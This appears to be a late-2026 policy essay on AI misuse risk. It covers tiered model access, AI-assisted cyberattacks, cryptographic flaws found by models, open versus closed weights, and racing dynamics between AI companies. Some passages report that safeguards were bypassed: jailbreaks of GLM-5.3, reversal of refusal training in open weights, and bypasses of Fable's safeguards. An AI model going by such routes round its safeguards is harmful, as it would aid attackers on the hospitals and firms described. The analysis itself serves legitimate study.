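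Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away the brush. The comparison holds only if programmers add new flaws more slowly than they remove old ones. Even then, safer software later would do little for a clinic that loses its records this year.

### Acting early or waiting

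In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to many inventions. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't understand its effects well enough to know what to change. Once the effects are clear, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. An official in 1900 could easily have kept cars out of a city center but had little reason to. The reasons were obvious by 1970, but by then people had arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

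The evidence dilemma is closely related to Collingridge's dilemma. Officials risk useless rules if they act early and serious damage if they wait. Collingridge's dilemma concerns technologies that become hard to change, and Bengio and colleagues add that early rules can become entrenched too, even when they do not work. A company that has spent heavily to comply with a useless test has some reason to want its competitors to face it too.

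The case for acting early is strongest while few organizations have a capability. A government or company can then decide who gets it next and give defenders the head start described in the last row of the table. Later, that decision would have little effect because attackers could use other models. Nordström also discusses the "pacing problem", that technology may change so quickly that rules are obsolete when they take effect. Some harms also leave no second chance, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered the extreme case of a discovery that would let a few people devastate civilization.

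People who prefer to wait can reply that early rules depend on forecasts, and a rule based on a bad forecast also does harm. If governments had banned flaw-finding models in the spring of 2026, software companies would have lost a tool that helped them repair flaws at a record rate that summer. Restrictions also slow learning, since people who never get a model cannot discover what it is good for. While governments wait, organizations can still install patches faster and replace old equipment, since neither requires knowing which model will be dangerous.

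Much of this disagreement is about which mistake would be easier to correct. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse. A limit on access that expires after three months meets that standard better than a permanent ban or publishing a model's weights, which nobody can recall. But a temporary limit helps only if somebody uses the time to repair systems and collect evidence.

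### One model in two versions

With its November release, Anthropic tried to act early without keeping the benefits from everyone. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are again one underlying model with different safeguards, and organizations that want Mythos apply through a verification program for either the life sciences or cybersecurity. Anthropic sorts users and their requests rather than separating the model's good abilities from its bad ones.

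Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains how this worked for the first pair in June. When a Fable user asked about certain sensitive topics, a less capable model answered. The company set the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model quickly. The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, sometimes by harmless requests. Requests on sensitive topics come mostly from people who work on them, so biologists and security engineers probably met the safeguards much more often than the average user.

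In August, Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, but it still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change supports one side's claim that the early restriction hindered harmless research and the other side's claim that it was easy to relax. It does not show that the new setting is safe, since misuse might take months to come to light.

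The timing of the release is also open to interpretation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered its Mythos-class model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and that it released a public version less than three months later. The delay may have given defenders a useful head start and engineers time to build safeguards. The initial alarm may also have been exaggerated, or commercial pressure may have led the company to abandon its caution too soon. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had released the model to everyone in the spring.

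OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In September, it judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI's plan to release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the company had earlier limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess the model.

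Verification reduces but does not remove uncertainty about who will use a model. A company can confirm that an applicant is a real hospital or security firm, but it cannot be sure what each employee will do, or that nobody will steal or resell the access.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

The evidence on attacks arrived late and was hard to interpret. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defense within months. In late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. Experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation on November 3, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, presented the agency's annual report. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns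 cyber chief* that, according to Horne, large providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had patched more than 1,000 in a month.

Anyone who favored waiting could reasonably have cited these reports. Three weeks later, the NCSC said in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two accounts may not conflict, because Horne's comparison was about the large number of newly discovered flaws, while the later post was about attacks on familiar weaknesses. Even so, the rise had been under way for perhaps two months before the agency described it publicly, so an official who waited for evidence of attacks would have started preparing after they had begun.

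The details also count against the more dramatic predictions. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the officials found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain. Attackers had become faster, more thorough and more persistent, at low cost. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were easy to detect because they created so much activity, although the officials warned that future tools might be stealthier.

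Much of the software was itself dual-use. Developers had built it for red teaming, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Attackers combined it with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Fable's safeguards could not stop attackers who used another company's model, and resellers can undermine any system that depends on knowing who the customer is. People disagree about how much harm open models add to what attackers could do anyway.

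These attacks resemble the second row of the table in that attackers became faster and many organizations did not. But the organizations were not waiting for anyone to discover a flaw or write a patch, because most of the fixes already existed. Uncertainty about the next model was a smaller obstacle to preventing these attacks than the failure to do work that everyone already knew was necessary.

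### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages private and proves who sent them, is a harder case. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to find a new line of attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was fortunate. Organizations were already moving to post-quantum cryptography, new methods that should withstand future quantum computers, so experts could find weak proposals before everyone depended on them. Green added that this assumes AI doesn't undermine all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on at once.

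On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government, and they withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the official US post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

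Here testing before release revealed a capability while few people had access to it and gave defenders some time, as its supporters hope it will. Cryptographers had already designed the replacement for a different threat. In terms of the table, the patch was ready before anyone found the flaw, and nearly all the remaining delay is installation. Two companies with large engineering staffs still expect to need months, and ordinary firms and public agencies will probably need longer.

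What others will do is much less certain. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed, so anyone with a sufficiently capable model might find them. Two companies did so independently, which suggests a third could. The companies noted that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses early, but it also means secrecy may protect people only temporarily.

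The announcement itself raised a dual-use problem, because naming the affected algorithms would have helped banks and hospitals decide what to replace first but would also have shown attackers where to look. The companies named none, so outsiders could not judge the danger for themselves. The Rupture Brief (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*, compared two notices from American officials dated December 2. In one, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but not yet close. Neither notice established how close it is, which a hospital director would need to know when deciding how much to spend this year.

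### Biology

Defenders need far longer to respond in biology than in software. A software company can send a patch around the world in hours, though customers may be slow to install it. For COVID-19, scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine in December, which was exceptionally fast. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and health workers had to give them. If F in the earlier rule is close to a year or more, defenders would need a very long lead, and they may not know which disease to prepare for.

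Tests are also less conclusive for weapons than for cyberattacks. Researchers can let a model attack a practice network, but they cannot safely ask a novice to make a weapon and see whether the model helps. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a novice would succeed.

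The concern extends beyond chatbots to specialized tools for biologists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that 23 percent of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, that 61.5 percent of those are fully open source, and that only 3 percent of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards. Potential for misuse is a judgment about what a tool might allow, not a count of harms. Cyber agencies can count attacks and correct their estimates within months. Officials responsible for biological risks have no comparable record, but a single failure could cause very great harm, so the case for acting early is stronger in biology even though the evidence is weaker. However, early limits on these tools would also hold back virologists, including people working on the next vaccine.

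## Whether powerful models should be released openly

Anthropic could tighten Fable's safeguards in June and loosen them in August because customers used the model on computers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control permanently. Some researchers see publication as the best protection against a few companies controlling AI, while others think it gives dangerous tools to anyone who wants them. They often argue about different things, partly because "openness" covers several practices with different risks.

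### Four kinds of openness

A developer can publish research on how it built a model. It can disclose which dangers it tested for and what it found. It can give people access to a model that stays on the developer's computers, either as ordinary customers or as vetted testers with fewer restrictions. Or it can release the weights. A developer can do any one of these without the others.

Releasing a model's weights also falls short of full open source. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, which other people need to replicate or properly study a model. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires.

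Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was an early attempt to judge different kinds of openness separately. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, openness about safety measures and a developer's goals still looked good, but openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities looked riskier, because it could make competition so close that no developer could win while using a safety method that caused delay or limited performance. Bostrom added that the answer may depend on whether the aim is to benefit people alive now or to count all future generations equally, which is a disagreement about values that measurement can't settle.

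Only the release of weights permanently takes a working model out of its developer's control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer can then no longer monitor use, improve the safeguards on existing copies, choose the users or withdraw the model. Anyone who downloads the weights needs only a computer large enough to run them. By contrast, a company can close a customer's account or stop publishing test results. Readers keep what they learn from a research paper, but they would still need chips, data and months of work to turn it into a model.

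### The case for open weights

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, defended openness in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He opposed plans to license the development of powerful models and wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. Requiring such a guarantee, he wrote, would in practice keep the full model from the public and give the few who still had it great power over everyone else.

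Defenders of open weights usually also argue that outsiders can examine an open model independently and that more people can use it. Some safety research requires the weights, including part of AISI's work. Developers also cannot choose who examines an open model. For example, Anthropic's staff tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and published unflattering results.

Researchers can examine a model without its weights being released to everyone, since a company can let selected outsiders study them under supervision. One weakness is that the company would decide who is qualified, though a government could decide instead. Scrutiny of weights is also less useful than scrutiny of open-source software. Developers can repair a flaw found in a program, and users have good reason to install the repair, whereas if an open model is found to help criminals, the developer can improve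 the next version but criminals can keep the old one.

Supporters of wider access can cite many real uses. Mozilla, which promotes open software, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones without a signal. But these examples are weak evidence for releasing powerful models, because a program that recognizes cassava disease is far less capable than the most advanced models. Someone could support open release for all such tools and still oppose it for a model that can break into computer networks.

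A better argument for releasing powerful models openly is that nobody can then take them away from their users. When Anthropic shut off Fable and Mythos in June, organizations lost tools they had begun to rely on, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. Open models are also often cheaper. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both Chinese open models. But attackers benefit from permanence and low prices as much as legitimate users such as hospitals do.

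The most ambitious argument for open release rests on the fear of concentrated power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considered that fear justified but still asked which aspects of AI research should stay closed. Open weights limit what a company can charge or demand of its customers, because the customers can switch to an open model. They do less to limit a company whose power comes from being ahead, since it can keep its best models unreleased and run far more copies than anyone else.

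Hardware also limits who can run an open model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so even at one byte each its weights fill about 320 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. People can rent larger machines or wait for smaller models. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. A few companies therefore have the newest capabilities for up to a year before they spread widely.

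### The case against open weights

Opponents of open release point out that users can remove an open model's safeguards. The developer can't control access to the model, so it relies mainly on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI reports that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

Some developers put few safeguards on their models in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with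 GLM's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison with Claude needs some caution.

People can also bypass the safeguards on closed models, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable in June, and criminals can buy stolen or resold access. But Anthropic responded within weeks by adding a classifier for all users, which Z.ai could not do for copies of its model already on other people's machines. Developers of open models might do better by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This could work for some narrow biological knowledge, but it is much less promising for software flaws, because a model that cannot recognize a flaw cannot help repair it.

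The second argument against release is that nobody can undo it, although the danger can fade. If defenders use newer models to repair the software that an open model from August 2026 can attack, that model will find fewer usable flaws each year. Old hospital equipment that nobody updates will stay exposed. Biological danger is much less likely to fade this way, because people cannot fix their bodies' vulnerability to a new disease as they would fix software.

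In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) compared fears about irreversible release with what had happened. In the spring, some commentators had said it would be a disaster if criminals obtained Mythos. Lambert considered GLM-5.3 the first open model to cross the same threshold as Mythos, and in early October, more than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that releasing Mythos openly in April would have accelerated existing risks but not created a new kind of danger.

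Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities and reports of hacks then rose sharply, and by the end of the month people were calling it "Black October". Lambert largely kept his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a costly change in how the whole industry handles software. The events are evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but it is unclear from them how much GLM-5.3 contributed, because attackers also had other models and rarely say which they used.

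### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging releases by marginal risk, the harm that open weights add beyond what people could already do with closed models or other existing technology. Criminals who used an open model might have done the same with older tools, so their use of it does not establish that releasing it made things worse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the marginal risk method.

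Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before users receive the update, and someone who reads a fix may be able to work out the flaw. In an October experiment, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In one attack, users would have exposed files on their computers just by visiting a web page.

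| Step | Applied to the Firefox attacks |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Criminals turn published repairs into web pages that steal visitors' files |
| Analyze the existing risk without open models | Skilled programmers can already study repairs by hand |
| Analyze existing defenses | Users are safe from each flaw once they install the update |
| Show the added risk | Epoch AI produced attacks for about $1,000 each |
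| Analyze how hard it is to defend against | Developers could shorten the wait between publishing a repair and sending it to users |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Nobody knows how many criminals would try this or how many people they could lure to the page |

The fourth row is incomplete because it gives only the $1,000 cost with an open model. Marginal risk is a difference, so the researchers would also need the cost of hiring a programmer or of using a closed model despite its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues found similar gaps throughout the literature in 2024. They judged the marginal risk low in some cases, but concluded that research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse was not yet sufficient to describe it. They also found that people who disagreed had often examined different steps. Models have improved greatly since then, which weakens any reassurance from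 the early evidence more than it weakens their method.

Marginal risk becomes harder to use when releases follow one another, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose criminals with old tools can break into 10 of every 100 small companies, and each new open model raises the number by 4. Five developers in turn can truthfully report a marginal risk of 4 companies in 100. After the fifth release, criminals can break into 30, three times as many as before, although no single release looked very serious. (These numbers are invented, and better defenses could also push the total down.)

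A developer deciding whether to release one model has good reason to compare it with the models already available, since withholding it would not remove them. A government deciding whether to allow such releases in general should compare the whole series of releases with the situation before it began. Both assessments can be correct and still support opposite decisions. Even for a single model, the estimate of added capability depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 adds little beyond the best closed models, a good deal beyond GLM-5.2, and an enormous amount beyond a search engine.

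### How far open models trailed in late 2026

Restricting a closed model has little lasting effect if open models soon match it. Researchers usually measure how far open models lag by taking the best open model's score and finding how long ago a closed model first reached it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trailed the leading models on December 3, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

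The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day each day. Raschka also counted only publicly available closed models. Companies may reach the same scores months earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind their best private models is probably longer.

Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the lag between open and closed models using a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the best open model in October, scored 160. Its score was between those of two closed models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which puts it six to seven months behind. The leading closed models scored 171. Some scores are based on only a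 few tests.

Government testers examined GLM-5.2, which was released in June. AISI tested models on 70 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated corporate network. A full attack on the network involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a good result does not mean that a model could break into a well-defended company. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests.

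| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| Lee and Barry, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, summer | Separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
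| AISI, summer | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, summer | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, which agrees with AISI's results on separate tasks. But CAISI put the model further behind in general ability than in cybersecurity, while a comparison of the two autumn studies suggests the reverse. Which gap is larger therefore seems to depend on the tests and the model, so we can't conclude that open models are always weakest at hacking.

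Public tests may make the gap look too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, probably because some developers tune their models to the public questions. The gap also changes sharply with individual releases. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb used one index to put DeepSeek V3 almost ten months behind in December 2024. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1, released by the same company the next month, was 130 days behind.

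### What the lag means for restrictions on closed models

A rule that restricts only closed models can delay the spread of a capability until an open model catches up, which gives defenders a head start. In the earlier example of a software flaw, they needed a head start of more than 32 days. Three months would be plenty for that repair, but far too little time for a hospital to replace its old equipment.

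The head start from Mythos Preview fits this account fairly well. Selected defenders received the model in April and, according to Fasano and colleagues, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3's weights were released in late summer. Anthropic and Lambert both treat that release as the end of the head start, although GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index (160 to 165). Attackers could still use any vulnerability that nobody had repaired.

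In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that governments could no longer confine these capabilities to harmless users. He was right about the outcome, but "moot" goes too far, since a few months of repairs are worth having. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe makes a more practical objection. Attackers can run open models in secret, and Saxe expects a black market to sell access to them, while the restrictions keep most defenders from using the best closed model. This implies that restricted access should include as many defenders as possible from the start, and that the restrictions should loosen once an open model has caught up, because they then mainly hold back people who obey the rules.

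A country could try to lengthen the lag by banning open releases. According to Mozilla, Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. On Raschka's figures, an American ban would have removed Ergo but left the more capable Kimi available to everyone, so the overall lag would still have been 93 days. Controls on the chips that foreign developers use might lengthen the lag, but they depend on relations between states.

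Developers of open models can themselves give defenders a head start by delaying release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Two weeks is enough time to fix some flaws, but not for most organizations to install the fixes, and a developer that waits longer gives its rivals time to release first. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, even six months would be too short to prepare a defense, so safety would depend on every capable developer withholding the weights.

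## Competition between AI companies

A developer that spends two extra weeks testing a model may lose customers to a rival that does not, and it cannot control how long its rivals test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the usual outcome, in which all the companies invest less in safety than they would prefer and keep roughly the same relative positions. Such a race, in which the advantage of being first leads competitors to give up some safety for speed, can happen even if every company wants to be safe.

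### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, includes two simple models of this problem. Suppose companies A and B each choose to be careful or to hurry. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
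|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Company A gets a higher payoff by hurrying, whatever company B does. If B is careful, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both hurry and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both were careful.

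These payoffs leave out the risk of a disaster. Suppose that if at least one company hurries its model, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each company loses 20 points. Each company's expected loss is then 2 points.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A hurries** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

The game is now a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to catch a hare. A does best by matching B's choice to be careful or to hurry. With these numbers, being careful is the better choice for A if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful.

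The two games need different policies. A promise to be careful achieves little in a prisoner's dilemma, because each company gains by breaking it. Somebody has to change the payoffs. A 2-point penalty for hurrying, for example, would make care the better choice whatever the other company does. Companies that expect to compete for many years can also restrain each other by threatening to retaliate, but the threat is weak if they think the winner of this race will be too far ahead to punish.

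In a stag hunt, companies need good reason to believe that their rivals are holding back, and inspections may be enough to provide it. Trust becomes harder to maintain as the number of rivals grows. If a company has seven rivals and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all seven are careful is 48 percent.

People disagree about which game AI developers are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) shows that the usual case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma. It disputes that case, arguing that racing increases several risks, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect, and makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. In the tables above, that estimate determines the game, which is a prisoner's dilemma if the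 expected loss is less than 1 point and a stag hunt if it is larger. So people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will often disagree about whether companies need penalties or only reassurance.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a risk which appears in every player's payoffs cancels out when they decide when to deploy, so even the risk of a very large catastrophe does not deter them from racing. Similarly, in the stag hunt table, if B is going to hurry anyway, A loses the 2 points whatever it does and still gains 1 by hurrying.

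### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The tables allow only two choices, but a company can also be somewhat careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a certain ability and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

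A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e stands for "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that one leads by an amount L. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team has two options:

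- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake. To get the higher score it has to cut its own safety to just below s − L, so it expects almost s − L.

The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − L, where s is the leader's safety level, L is its lead and e is the level of enmity. This simplifies to s ≤ L/e. The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses a safety level of L/e, up to a maximum of 1.

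With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, accepting a 60 percent chance of a disaster that neither team wants. The follower then expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it stays behind and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the follower would expect 0.35 from staying behind and almost 0.5 from overtaking, so it would cut its precautions to get ahead.

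A larger lead allows more caution. With the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe. If enmity fell to 0.2, a lead of 0.2 would be enough, which is why Armstrong and his coauthors recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. If the teams are exactly level, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

### More teams and more information

The paper also has formulas for larger numbers of teams and for teams that know less. It assumes that each team's ability is set at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is low, a team gains more from skimping on safety than from its ability. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

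| What teams know | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, five teams | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, even their own | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own ability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every row, but not always at higher values of μ. If ability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own ability, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

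More surprisingly, knowing more about each other's ability can lead teams to take less care over safety. Teams that know nobody's ability, including their own, have to choose one level of safety for every possible gap between them, and across most of those gaps a small cut in safety would not change who wins. When two teams know they are almost level, each knows that a small cut would put it ahead. However, at an enmity of 0.5, the race is safer when teams know everyone's ability than when they know only their own.

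Later work has narrowed this result. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that disclosure can calm a race if rivals discover that they are far apart, but make it worse if they discover that they are close. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider companies that choose when to stop development permanently, where the risk ends once all have stopped. If a company learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, both keep going longer and the risk of ruin rises. Prompt information about whether a rival is holding back therefore makes restraint easier, even though information about its capabilities can be dangerous.

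The percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that every cut in safety brings an equal gain in speed, and that a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Real companies release one AI system after another and share a market, and some safety work improves the product. These differences suggest that the model exaggerates the pressure to cut safety in ordinary releases. But it may understate the danger by assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, since a company in third place could also release something harmful.

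### The University of Chicago research

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago, with Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University, asked how the number of companies affects a race to artificial general intelligence. They used a mathematical model, so their findings follow from its assumptions rather than from data on what companies have done. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival.

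Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of those resources toward speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. They also found that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

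The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". As a hypothetical example, suppose a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the other firms' race has a 60 percent chance of causing one. A firm that stays out expects to lose 60. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 62 percent, but the firm gets a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 80 if there is no catastrophe, so its expected loss falls to 54.4. Even a firm sure to win the prize if there is no catastrophe would expect to lose 31.6, and every firm would be better off if nobody raced.

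Competition helps explain why the heads of AI companies warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may support regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind every firm reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up.

The research gives less support to simply restricting resources such as computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can leave more for safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Another possibility is a public project that puts safety before speed, which could encourage private firms to be more cautious. Limiting competitors would leave decisive capabilities with fewer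 firms, while a public project would give them to a government. The model's measure of risk does not include how the owners might use them.

### What one careful company can achieve

In the Chicago model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too. Gan (2026) is less hopeful in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three companies during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months, with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting how much computing power each uses to improve its models, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent.

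If only one company limits itself to that level, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on such research from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. One company's restraint achieves about 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would. Gan took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe under racing from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at the assumed speed. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies are racing this hard. If the risk under racing is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69, which is still a large reduction.

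Gan also finds that full openness would end the race. If every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all of the risk that its own research added. Bostrom feared in 2017 that openness would make competition so close that no company could work on safety without falling behind. Both could be right, because in practice companies publish late and leave much out, which brings rivals closer together without removing the advantage of being first.

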